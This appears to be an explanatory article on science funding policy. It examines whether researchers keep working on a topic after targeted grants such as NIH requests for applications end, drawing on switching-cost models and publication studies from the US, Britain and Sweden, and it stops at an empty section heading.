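# What happens to research topics when targeted funding ends

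## What targeted research funding is and how continued work on a topic is measured

Targeted research funding is money that a funder reserves for research on a topic the funder has chosen. A government agency might set aside money for five years of work on a neglected infection, or a foundation might do the same for battery chemistry. The funder wants results from the funded period, but usually also hopes that researchers will continue working on the topic afterwards with money from other sources. Economists and scholars of science policy have tracked grant winners' publications to see whether this happens. Their findings differ partly because they define continued work on a topic differently.

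### Targeted and open funding

The usual alternative is open funding, in which researchers propose their own topics and compete on the merits of their proposals. Funders also call it response-mode or investigator-initiated funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, offers both targeted and open funding.

The NIH's main form of targeted funding is the request for applications (RFA), a one-time call for proposals. According to NIH's *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)*, an RFA covers a well-defined scientific area and gives the amount of money set aside, the expected number of awards and the application due date. NIH's *Understand Funding Opportunities* notes that an RFA usually has one due date and that the institute issuing it usually convenes its own review panel. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases,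 funds applications mostly in order of their scores until the set-aside money runs out. Applicants who lose can still pursue the topic by submitting the same project as an open application.

NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they write requests for applications (RFAs) to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. His paper *The Elasticity of Science* uses RFAs to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. If RFAs go to subjects that researchers were not choosing on their own, some researchers will probably leave those subjects once the money stops.

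In December 2007, for example, the NIH sought a data centre for the Human Microbiome Project, its effort to characterise the microbes that live in and on the human body. *A Data Analysis & Coordination Center (DACC) for the Human Microbiome Project* (2007) offered a single award of about $2 million a year for five years, and applicants had a little over two months to respond. The winner would build a public portal for the project's data, coordinate standards and help other teams with analysis. Plans for support beyond the five years were "indefinite", and the NIH expected the centre to reach its goals within that term.

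Targeted funding has grown over recent decades, according to *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), but the NIH is now reducing it. In *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* (2026), Lorsch, the agency's deputy director for extramural research, reported that active funding opportunities fell from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end, and presented the cut as a way to give researchers more freedom to choose their topics. In *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026), a former NIH official writing as formernih instead counted new announcements, and found 756 in 2024, 120 in 2025 and 14 in 2026 up to mid-March. The official blames the drop on new layers of political approval, and points out that 271 of the 391 announcements that NIH institutes drafted and forecast in 2025 never opened. Both counts include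 broad, open announcements, so neither gives the number of RFAs.

### Fixed terms and funding cliffs

Some programmes have an end date from the start. The NIH Common Fund, a pool of money for projects that cut across the agency's institutes, makes what NIH calls "time-limited investments of 10 years or less". Under NIH's *Common Fund Program Lifecycle*, a finished programme either stimulates research that the individual institutes then fund, or passes its products to an institute or another body that finds them useful. Successor funding is money from another source that supports a topic after its original funding ends. Whether a topic lasts often depends mainly on this funding, which a fixed-term programme cannot guarantee.

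A funding cliff is a sharp fall in funding, or a sudden end to its growth, after a period of expansion. Growth in the NIH's overall budget ended suddenly after the budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the agency's programme for new tools in neuroscience, fell sharply, from $680 million in fiscal 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Part of the programme's money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set varying annual amounts in advance up to fiscal 2026. In 2023 this temporary funding rose by $298 million, and Congress cut the programme's regular budget by $238 million. The regular budget then stayed flat when the temporary funding shrank.

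The total recovered to $429 million for 2026, including $195 million from the Cures Act, according to the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). The end of the Act, whose date had been known for a decade, therefore removes 45% of the budget unless Congress replaces the money. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* describes an appeal by 150 organisations for $468 million in the following year.

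Even so, the BRAIN Initiative kept issuing new targeted calls. On 31 August 2026 it gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for around $1 million a year, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Such a short deadline probably favours teams already working on the subject, who would have had reasons to continue with or without the grant.

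### Researcher, centre and field

A topic can persist at three levels, and persistence at one does not imply persistence at another. An individual researcher may keep working on it. A centre or team may survive as an organisation, with its staff, equipment and name. The field as a whole may also continue to produce papers and attract students and newcomers, regardless of who does the work.

The number of original grantees who stay with a topic is an unreliable measure of whether the topic survives. Suppose a programme funds thirty laboratories, and five years after it ends, twenty-five have gone back to their old subjects. The field can still be thriving if their data and methods have drawn in two hundred people who never had a grant from the programme. If instead all thirty laboratories carry on but nobody joins them, the topic disappears as their leaders retire. The survival of a research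 centre is also an unreliable measure, because a centre can stay open by moving to whatever subject the next funder will pay for, or close after doing its job. If the microbiome data centre had closed in its sixth year, with its data safe in public archives and in daily use, the NIH would have had little reason to call that a failure.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funding works, separates these levels. The project described in its *Research funding landscape analysis* looks for lasting shifts among the principal investigators (PIs), the researchers who lead the grants, and separately for shifts in national research and in other funding schemes. Most publication studies cover only the PIs, because funders have lists of their names.

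### Ways to measure persistence

The simplest measure is the share of former grantees who have published at least one paper on the topic since the grant ended. It is easy to explain but very lenient. Publishing is slow, so a paper that appears a year after the grant may describe experiments that the grant paid for, yet that one paper is enough for a grantee to count as still working on the topic.

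The share of a researcher's papers that deal with the topic gives a better idea of how much effort they still put into it. But someone has to decide which papers count, including borderline ones.

Continued work on a topic can also be measured by scoring how similar a researcher's papers are to the text of a funding call. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, did this for 21 calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held between 2011 and 2018. They trained a text-analysis algorithm on the titles and abstracts of researchers' publications. The algorithm gives rare words more weight and reduces the vocabulary to 200 underlying topics, so texts can score as similar even if their wording differs. Mancuso and Broström scored every paper against the call, averaged the scores for each researcher and year, and smoothed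 the result over three years. The score has no natural unit, so they report changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary across researchers. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to translate into papers or working hours. The data also cover only five years from the call, and a multi-year grant takes up much of that time, so the study is better evidence of how calls draw researchers to a topic than of what happens after the funding ends.

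Other studies compare researchers' later work with their own earlier work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) measured how similar each later article was to the researcher's earlier articles by dividing the number of subject keywords they share by the number of distinct keywords in the two sets together. Researchers who leave a funded topic may move to a third subject instead of returning to their earlier one, so low similarity to a funding call does not imply high similarity to past work.

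Another approach uses citations instead of words. Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another, so an algorithm can sort a large body of literature into clusters. Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, used such clusters to follow the mix of topics in British grantees' publications before, during and after a grant. RoRI's classification has more than 4,000 clusters. Even a productive scientist has no papers in most of them, so one new paper can look like a dramatic change of direction. Brady, Traag and colleagues, in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, use a statistical correction to reduce these apparent shifts. Clusters also reflect authors' citation habits and may not match the funder's idea of a topic. Work on "sustainable water management", the subject of one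 Swiss programme, could fall into many clusters.

The choice of documents also affects how much change a funder sees. It will see more if it reads only project reports than if it reads everything its grantees publish. In Norwegian and Swiss data, RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, while the same researchers' complete output shifted much less. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) found a similar gap between the projects that the European Union and the NIH funded and the papers that resulted.

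The basic measure for a centre is whether it still exists some years after its targeted funding ends. One can then ask who pays for it and whether it still works on the original topic. For a field, one can count papers, active researchers and new entrants.

### A worked example

Suppose ten researchers gave 10% of their papers to a topic before a targeted grant, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. The grant period added 30 percentage points, of which 10 remain:

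(20 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 1/3

One third of the shift has persisted and the rest has reverted. Suppose each of the ten researchers wrote ten papers after the grant, and 20 of those 100 papers are on the topic. Two researchers wrote seven of the 20 each, six wrote one each, and two wrote none. The funder can report that 80% of the researchers continued, because eight of the ten have published on the topic since the grant ended.

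| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Researchers with at least one later paper on the topic | 80% |
| Researchers who give most of their papers to the topic | 20% |
| Topic's share of papers, relative to its share during the grant | 50% |
| Part of the original shift that remains | 33% |

All of these figures are correct and describe the same ten people. The 80% is weaker evidence of continued work than it looks, because this measure can give the same result whether a group has partly kept up its work on the topic or fully returned to its earlier level. Suppose the group had returned to 10%, each member had written 15 papers, and each paper had an independent 10% chance of being on the topic. The expected share of members with at least one paper on the topic would then be 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%.

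### Why a comparison group is needed

Even a good measure of continued work cannot isolate the grant's effect, because researchers also change topics without prompting from a funder. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) reports that they do so more and more. A topic may also be growing everywhere, in which case grantees would have published more on it anyway. People who apply for funding on a topic also tend to be interested in it already.

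Analysts partly address this by matching each grantee with researchers who didn't receive the grant but resembled the grantee beforehand. Mancuso and Broström matched researchers on career length, publication record, gender and several other traits, and on how similar their work was to the call in each of the five years before it.

They then applied a second method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other:

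(grantees after − grantees before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In the worked example, grantees went from 10% to 20%. If similar researchers without the grant went from 10% to 15% over the same years, the estimated effect is 10 − 5 = 5 percentage points, and half of the apparent persistence would have happened anyway. The method relies on the assumption that without the grant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Analysts can check whether they did so in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because a scientist who privately decided to change subject a month before the funding call would look the same in the earlier data as one who hadn't.

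The results also depend heavily on the comparison group. Madsen and Nielsen compared holders of targeted grants with holders of open grants, which separates the effect of a prescribed topic from the effect of having money. Rejected applicants are also a useful comparison group because they wanted the same grant. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), the final version of the Swedish study, found that applicants moved towards the call more than non-applicants, but that rejected applicants moved about as much as winners. Comparing winners only with non-applicants could have made the whole shift look like an effect of the money.

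The call may still have had an effect. Writing a proposal takes months of reading and talking to possible partners, and that alone may change what someone works on. Rejected applicants may also have found funding elsewhere, as the NIH's resubmission rules allow. Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the effect of the grants from applicants' prior interest.

Comparison groups can also lead studies to underestimate a programme's effect on its field. If the programme is so successful that researchers without grants take up the topic, the comparison group also does more work on it, and the measured effect shrinks.

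## The cost of changing topic: theory and evidence from NIH calls

Researchers who change topic have to learn a new literature, find new equipment and build a reputation among people who don't know their work. Their switching cost is the time, equipment, skill and reputation they give up by moving. When switching costs are high, a funder has to spend more to bring researchers to a new topic, but these costs can also keep researchers there after the money ends, because leaving would mean bearing them again.

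### When it pays to go back

Suppose a researcher has spent several years on a funder's topic and the grant has just ended. Each topic has a yearly value to the researcher, which covers everything they care about, including their interest in the work and their chances of winning further grants. Moving back has a one-off cost. The researcher returns to the old topic if:

(yearly value of old topic − yearly value of new topic) × years left > cost of moving back

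If the old topic is worth 10 a year and the new one 9, a researcher with five years left to work gains 1 a year by returning, or 5 in total. This is more than the cost of moving back, which is 3, so the researcher returns.

Now suppose the grant has given the researcher a well-equipped laboratory and a good reputation in the new field, so that the new topic is worth 9.6 a year. Returning to the old topic would gain only 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the researcher stays. They still prefer the old topic and would not have left it without the grant.

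The result depends heavily on how many years remain in the researcher's career. With 20 years left instead of five, the same gap of 0.4 a year adds up to 8, which is enough for the researcher to return to the old topic. Switching costs alone therefore do little to keep young researchers on the new topic. To keep them, a programme has to make its topic almost as rewarding as the one they left.

The model also shows why a large number of applicants is a poor predictor of whether researchers will stay once the funding ends. Suppose a researcher with nine years left can get a four-year grant that raises the yearly value of the new topic from 9 to 13. Moving to the new topic costs 6, and moving back costs 3.

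| Plan | Gain compared with never moving |
|---|---|
| Stay with the old topic throughout | 0 |
| Move and remain after the grant | (4 × 3) − 6 − (5 × 1) = 1 |
| Move and return after the grant | (4 × 3) − 6 − 3 = 3 |

The researcher does best by taking the grant and returning to their earlier topic when it ends. An applicant can plan this from the start and still do good work on the funder's topic for four years.

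In the example, returning to the old topic costs half as much as the first move, and there are good reasons to expect a return to cost less. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and that researchers' past work shapes which new ideas they look for and how they judge them. Someone who returns to an old topic has already done most of the necessary spending and learning. They know the literature and may still own the equipment, and grant reviewers in the field remember them. Many will have kept a small project going on the old topic throughout.

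The advantage of having an earlier subject to return to fades with time away from it, as technicians find other jobs and methods change. Students who trained on the funded topic never had this advantage, so leaving would mean moving to a subject that is new to them. A programme that trains many students may therefore keep more people on its topic than one that gives the same money to established laboratories, even though the students have more years left in which to change topic.

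### When temporary money can redirect research for good

So far the value of the new topic has depended only on what the grant did for one researcher. It may also depend on how many other people have worked on it. Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built the best-known economic model in which this makes a temporary subsidy permanent in its effect. Their subject was energy. Scientists choose each period whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they go where a successful invention will earn more. Other things being equal, the payoff to clean research relative to dirty research is proportional to:

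(quality of clean technology / quality of dirty technology)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here ε measures how easily buyers can replace one kind of energy with the other, and α, a number between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of machines in production. If the two kinds of energy are good substitutes, ε is above 1 and the exponent is positive. Research is then most profitable in whichever technology is already ahead, so scientists work on that one and its lead grows. A subsidy can break this pattern by paying scientists to work on the lagging technology until it catches up, after which they keep working on it without the subsidy.

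A small example shows why the length of the programme matters. Suppose the exponent is 1 and the new technology starts at half the quality of the old one. Whichever technology scientists work on improves by 10% a year, while the other stands still. A five-year subsidy brings the new technology to 0.5 × 1.1^5, or 81% of the old one's quality. When the subsidy ends, scientists return to the old technology and the gap widens again. An eight-year subsidy brings the new technology to 107%, and scientists stay with it. The five-year programme therefore funds more than half of the necessary work without causing a lasting change of direction. If the programme starts later, when the new technology has fallen to a quarter of the old one's quality, the subsidy has to last 15 years.

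In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2016) found evidence of such path dependence among car makers. Firms that had patented more clean technology later patented more of it, and so did firms whose inventors worked near others doing clean research. Higher fuel prices also pushed firms towards clean patents.

The argument carries over to academic research only under three conditions. First, work on a topic has to make later work on it more rewarding, for example by producing shared data and tools, or journals and review panels that take the subject seriously. Second, the new topic has to compete with the old one for the same researchers and money. If the two are complements, as when better microscopes make cell biology more valuable, ε is below 1 and the model predicts that research will shift to the lagging subject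 without help. Third, the programme has to last long enough, or spend enough, to pass the tipping point, which a funder can't locate in advance. The 2012 model also assumes that scientists change topic freely and choose by their immediate payoff. Switching costs would make it harder to draw scientists to the new topic, but would also help to keep them there if the money ran out slightly too early.

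Competition between scientists can work against a topic whose rewards lie in the future. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, sets out a two-period model by Acemoglu (2011) of this problem. One technology already has buyers, and an alternative may find them later. With probability p, demand moves to the alternative in the second period. With probability v, another scientist makes further progress in the meantime and takes the reward. Someone who improves the existing technology gets paid now, and again later if demand stays put and nobody overtakes them. Work on the alternative pays only if demand moves and nobody else overtakes them first:

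weight on existing technology = 1 + (1 − v)(1 − p)

weight on alternative = (1 − v)p

With p at 0.3 and v at 0.5, the weights are 1.35 and 0.15, so a success in the existing technology is worth nine times as much to a scientist as one in the alternative. If competition rises and v reaches 0.8, the ratio grows to 19. Who makes the discovery matters less to society, which would therefore benefit from more work on the alternative than scientists choose to do. A targeted grant can pay for that work, but when it ends, the same incentives lead researchers back to the existing technology unless demand has shifted to the alternative by then.

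Myers concludes from this that switching costs, usually seen as waste, can be useful. They keep some scientists working in unfashionable fields, which is valuable if those fields later turn out to matter. He also reports an objection by the economist Samuel Kortum, who asked how much competition discourages scientists compared with how much they gain by learning from more colleagues. If the learning matters more, a busy topic could attract people permanently, much as in the energy model.

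All of this assumes that there are scientists to redirect. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the number of scientists responds only slightly to funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so much of any increase in government spending raises the pay of existing scientists. In US survey data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research this spending buys could be 30 to 50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for firms that get no federal money.

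Goolsbee studied pay across whole occupations. A single topic should be easier to expand than science as a whole, because it can draw people from neighbouring topics. How much easier depends on what scientists require in return for switching topics, which Myers estimated.

### How much money it takes to move a scientist

Myers studied which scientists responded to the NIH's requests for applications (RFAs) in the 2000s. Researchers who cared only about money would apply to the calls offering the most, but if changing topic is difficult, they should apply mainly to calls close to their existing work.

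Myers measured closeness with the algorithm that suggests related articles to users of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. It breaks two texts down into topics and adds up their overlap:

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight in a × weight in b)

weight in a text = λ × √(1/f)

λ rises with the number of times a topic's words occur in the text, and f is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. A topic that is 100 times rarer gets ten times the weight in each text, so it counts 100 times as much when both texts share it. The algorithm's designers tuned it to agree with human judgements. Myers used the algorithm to compare each call with each scientist's earlier papers.

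He then paired about 140,000 scientists who might have applied with the calls open to them, which gave 20,221,541 pairs. Only about 5.5 pairs in every 10,000 led to an application, or roughly 11,000 in all. The model explains these decisions by the money on offer, the scientist's similarity to the call and the expected number of rivals:

probability of applying = constant + σ × similarity + φ × money + δ × expected rivals + other factors

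The other factors in Myers's model of who applies include each scientist's fixed traits and the competition they expect. Competition matters because a large call attracts many applicants, and scientists who foresee this may stay away. Ignoring this would make money seem to matter less than it does. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers first estimated the model without rivals and used it to predict every scientist's chance of applying. For each scientist, he added up the predictions for everyone else to get the expected competition. When he estimated the model again with that figure included, the estimated response to money rose by more than 70%.

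Similarity still mattered far more than money. The table shows how many extra applications there were per 10,000 pairs when either factor rose by one standard deviation, for several ways of scoring a scientist's earlier work.

| Scientist's papers compared with the call | More money | More similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar paper of the past five years | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Most similar paper of the whole career | 4.2 | 23.5 |
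| Average over all papers | 4.8 | 20.0 |
| Median over all papers | 4.7 | 15.1 |

Most of the response comes from scientists whose work is closest to a call's topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short summary of the research, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Most scientists with less similar work, whom a funder might hope to attract, hardly respond.

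Myers compared the two effects and found that moving a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their earlier work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. His example shows how short that distance is. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a typical next project would be to test a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV in the same species. A project one standard deviation closer to the earlier work would be to test a dengue vaccine, also in rhesus monkeys. The scientist would be indifferent between the two only if expected funding for the DNA vaccine project were four times as large.

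In his lecture slides, Myers also expresses the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 1% change in expected funding can change similarity by about 0.1%. At that rate, a 20% increase in expected funding would change similarity by about 2%.

Myers also checked the cost of changing topic by comparing the size of NIH awards for targeted and open research. If changing topic were free, scientists would apply to any call that offered better terms until the extra competition removed the advantage, so an advantage that lasts must compensate for some cost of entering. RFA awards were about 8% larger than open awards in the same research area and period. Among scientists who had won both kinds, the RFA award was about 22% larger in its first year and 12% larger over its lifetime. These differences are much smaller than a fourfold increase. The NIH mostly pays scientists to make small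 changes of topic, and those who would have to make larger changes don't apply.

Myers discusses at length a weakness in the comparison of awards, which is that scientists may dislike a call for reasons other than its distance from their work. The neglected areas that RFAs target may be neglected because progress there is slow. If so, the extra money partly compensates scientists for a dull or difficult subject, and the comparison overstates the cost of changing topic. Politics might instead lead the comparison to understate that cost, because members of Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patients' groups, and this lobbying tends to be stronger where the scientific opportunities are better.

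But a request from Congress rarely determines the content of a call. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for instance, a request for a vaccine became one part of an RFA on drugs and vaccines against many pathogens. Myers's slides also report that RFAs do not seem to follow fashionable topics.

The model covers only a single decision, which is its main limitation for studying what happens after a grant. Myers acknowledges that scientists may consider how a move would affect their later prospects, but leaves this out of the estimates. The fourfold figure therefore reflects all the consequences that applicants expected from moving. If they expected to return to their old topic when the grant ended, it includes the cost of returning. If they hoped the grant would open a lasting new line of work, it is lower than the cost of the first move alone. The estimates can't separate these cases.

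The result also comes from one agency in one period, and biomedical laboratories depend on expensive equipment and animals. Scientists who work mainly with pencil and paper or downloadable software have less to replace when they change subject. Switching is probably easier for them, though they still need to learn the new field and become known in it. The NIH data don't show how much easier.

### What winners published afterwards

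Myers also followed applicants' later papers. For each of the five years after the award decision, he estimated how much winning an RFA grant changed the similarity between a scientist's papers and the call. To reduce the risk that the estimates reflected winners being better scientists, he used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes the chance of winning but, by assumption, affects later papers in no other way. His instrument was the application's distance from the funding line.

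Published accounts of the result disagree about whether winners stay with the new topic. Mancuso and Broström write in their 2023 working paper that winners' papers were very similar to the call at first, but that "this similarity decreases again a few years after obtaining the funds". In his own slides, Myers asks whether redirections are persistent, answers "yes", and adds that targeted grants cause significant changes in winners' trajectories.

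Both descriptions could be true of the same numbers. If, hypothetically, winning raised similarity by 0.6 in the second year and 0.3 in the fifth, the effect would have halved, but winners would still be closer to the call than they would have been without the grant. Myers knows his own estimates best, so his study is poor support for the claim that NIH winners returned fully to their old topics.

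It is also weak evidence that researchers stay with a topic after the money ends, because the five years after the award decision cover little more than the grant itself. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), describing a draft of the research, says RFA grants typically last four years. Myers reports average awards of about $399,000 in the first year and $1.9 million in total, which suggests closer to five. Publication delays weaken the evidence further. Winners can also apply to renew their grants, so some of those who stayed with the topic were probably still receiving NIH money for it.

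Simple averages are also an unreliable guide to whether applicants left the topic. Among RFA applicants, winners and losers together, the average similarity score for papers on which the applicant was first or last author fell from 83 before the decision to 59 afterwards. Over the same period, the average impact factor of the journals they published in, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, fell by more than half, and it fell just as sharply among applicants for open grants. The cause of that drop, which may be that some applicants published few or no later papers, could also have lowered the similarity scores.

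The Swedish study found that losing applicants moved towards the call about as much as winners, which is hard to reconcile with Myers's claim that winning changes scientists' direction. The two studies used different methods in different countries. The Swedish average over all applicants can also hide an effect on those near the funding line, the group Myers's instrument picks out. Later studies that track publications over a longer period offer more direct evidence on work done after the grant, and Madsen and Nielsen found that British grantees tended to drift back towards their original subjects.

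### How well redirected work does

A researcher's decision to stay with the new topic also depends on how well the work goes. If the papers get few citations, the next grant is harder to win, which makes the topic less valuable to the researcher just when the original money runs out.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further people moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. The study measured this distance by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its author cited before. A paper that draws on the same mix of journals as the author's earlier work scores 0, and one with no overlap scores 1. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades. Researchers with and without grants suffered it alike.

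A simple correlation of this kind could mislead, because people may change topic when their old work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at outside events that pushed researchers to move, such as the retraction of an important paper they were building on. The penalty remained in such cases, and also among researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. This makes it more likely that the distance of the move itself causes the penalty.

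Other studies, several of them reviewed by Alnor in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, find that a change of direction can benefit scientists. Yu and colleagues (2021) found that physicists who made larger changes between the early and late parts of their careers gained more in citations. In biomedicine, de Rassenfosse and colleagues (2022) divided careers into three-year windows. Scientists did better if they concentrated on a few subjects within a window, and also if they changed subjects from one window to the next. Zeng and colleagues, in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that frequent switchers received fewer citations, but that the most productive scientists switched rarely early in their careers and often later.

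These results can be reconciled because the career studies follow scientists for longer. Hill and colleagues score each paper by its distance from the author's past work, so they capture the poor reception of a newcomer's papers. The career studies also cover the period after the newcomer has settled in. A scientist's first few papers after a move may do poorly, but the scientist may recover later if they stay long enough. A grant that ends during those early years would give its holders a reason to leave just before they began to benefit from the move. Survivorship complicates this reading, since scientists whose change of direction failed may have stopped publishing and dropped out of the career data.

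Targeted grants do not seem to produce unusually weak papers, at least at the NIH. In the analysis with the most controls, Myers found that winning a grant raised the average impact factor of a scientist's later journals by about 7%, whether the grant was targeted or open. The number of papers was, if anything, higher for targeted grants. Myers suggests that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. Because similarity strongly influenced who applied, most winners changed topic only slightly, which should bring only a small penalty.

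French evidence is less favourable. Mancuso and Broström describe a study by Carayol and Lanoë (2017) of a national agency that France set up in 2005 to fund projects through both thematic and open calls. Research from the open calls received more citations, but scientists with thematic grants gained more new co-authors. This could matter more for persistence than a few years' citations, because a researcher with colleagues in the new field has people to apply for money with when the grant ends.

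Colleagues can also make up for a newcomer's inexperience. In his study of nearly a million biomedical papers, Alnor separates a team's experience, the amount of work it has done on a topic, from its specialisation, the share of its work on that topic. A postdoctoral researcher whose five papers are all on heart transplants is more specialised than a professor who has written 25 of 50 papers on them, but the professor has five times the experience. Papers by more experienced or more specialised teams were more likely to be among the 5% most cited, and the association was markedly stronger for experience. The same pattern held in two stricter comparisons of 31,683 and 9,588 papers.

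The study is correlational, and good teams may accumulate experience because they are good. Still, it suggests that a researcher from another field can avoid some of the penalty by joining people who already know the topic. A call that requires mixed teams may be a less expensive way to help researchers change topic than one that offers larger grants to newcomers working alone.

Researchers who spend years on a funder's topic become less specialised in their old one but keep their experience of it, which is one reason returning can be easy. After they return, they also keep what they learned under the grant, and could take up the funder's topic again more easily if new money appeared.

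Skills can also remain useful beyond the purpose for which they were originally funded. Myers gives the example of Subsurface Insights, a small company in New Hampshire that won a grant from the US Department of Energy to monitor contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat in underground water. A count of its work on contamination would show it leaving the topic, although it had found new customers for what it learned.

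## Publication studies of grant winners before, during and after targeted grants

Four recent studies compare what researchers published before and after they won targeted grants. They are the most direct evidence on whether grant winners stay with a funder's topic, but their findings seem to conflict at first. British winners of targeted grants changed subject more than winners of open grants, but most of the difference had disappeared after the grants ended. In Norway and Switzerland, the two groups did not clearly differ. Swedish winners moved no further towards the funder's topic than unsuccessful applicants did. American energy researchers moved towards the topics of their grants.

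| Country | Researchers | Comparison group | Measure | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 900 holders of targeted grants | 9,575 holders of open grants | Similarity to the researcher's own earlier papers | After the grant, with no fixed length |
| Norway and Switzerland | Holders of targeted grants from the national funders | Holders of open grants | Mix of topics in all papers | After the grant |
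| Sweden | 1,234 applications to 21 calls, 152 of them successful | Rejected applicants, and researchers who did not apply | Similarity to the text of the call | Five years from the call |
| United States | Holders of federal energy research grants | Matched researchers | Similarity to the topic of the grant | "After funding" |

### How much of the shift remained in Britain

Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 researchers with grants from two British research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences (EPSRC) and one for biology and biotechnology (BBSRC). *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, Madsen's 2021 doctoral thesis, contains an earlier version of the study with the same grantees and conclusions, and gives the size of each shift.

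The study sorts each grantee's papers into those published before the grant, those the grantee reported as results of the grant, and other papers published after it ended. It then assigns every paper to one of 868 topics and compares the mix of topics in two sets of papers:

similarity = Σ(p × q) / (√Σp² × √Σq²)

Here p and q are a topic's shares of the papers in the two sets, and the sums run over all topics. The score is 1 if the two sets have the same mix of topics and 0 if they have no topic in common. The average scores were as follows.

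| Papers compared | Targeted grants | Open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers and the grant's papers | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Earlier papers and later papers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The grant's papers and later papers | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Papers from targeted grants, where the funder chose the topic, differed more from the grantees' earlier work than papers from open grants did. After the grants ended, the two groups' papers differed from their earlier work by almost the same amount. Targeted grantees' later papers were also less similar to their grant papers than open grantees' later papers were to theirs.

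Madsen and Nielsen compared grantees who had similar publication and citation records, career lengths and disciplines, and whose grants were of similar size and type. Among the 5,184 researchers this left, the gap in similarity between the two groups was 0.084 for the grant's papers (95% interval 0.058 to 0.111) and 0.021 for later papers (0.002 to 0.041), so about a quarter of the extra shift remained in later papers. In another statistical model, which better accounts for researchers who changed completely or not at all, the gaps were 0.055 and 0.015, and the gap for later papers was too small to distinguish from zero. Even the gap of 0.084 is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

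Holders of open grants also seemed to leave their old topics and then return, although no funder had asked them to change topics. This suggests that some of the pattern comes from how the study sorts papers. It compares everything a researcher published before the grant with the output of one project, which naturally covers fewer topics.

Suppose a chemist has always written 80% of their papers on catalysts and 20% on batteries, and continues to do so. If a targeted grant pays for the battery work, the similarity between the chemist's earlier papers and the grant's papers is:

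0.2 / √(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.24

If an open grant pays for the catalyst work instead, the score is 0.97. Earlier and later papers score 1 in both cases. With the targeted grant, the chemist appears to shift a lot and then return completely, despite having changed nothing.

Researchers had a reason to act like this chemist, because EPSRC's success rates were consistently higher for targeted proposals than for open ones. A researcher with several lines of work could improve the chance of funding by submitting whichever one fitted the council's priorities. The British study is therefore good evidence that grantees' later work looked much like their earlier work, but weaker evidence that they changed topics during the grant.

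The study also leaves out people who stopped publishing, because it included only grantees with at least two papers in each period. It treats all later papers as one group, so it can't show whether researchers returned within a year or more gradually. Some grantees held several grants at once, and another targeted grant may have paid for their later work. The study excludes the grant's own papers from the later period so that delayed results aren't counted as continued interest, but this could also exclude real follow-up work that a grantee credited to the old grant.

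The matching was also far from perfect. On a scale from 0 (identical groups) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between the two kinds of grantee fell only from 0.975 to 0.915, although such scores tend to be high when researchers match on many traits. Targeted grants might still attract people who change subject often, but if that explained the shift, targeted grantees' later papers should also have differed from their early ones much more than open grantees' did.

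A grantee could also keep the funder's topic alongside their older ones. Madsen and Nielsen looked for this with a diversity index, which rises if a researcher works on more topics, divides papers more evenly among them or works on topics that are further apart. They found no sign that targeted grants made researchers' work more diverse than open grants did.

### Whole publication records in Norway and Switzerland

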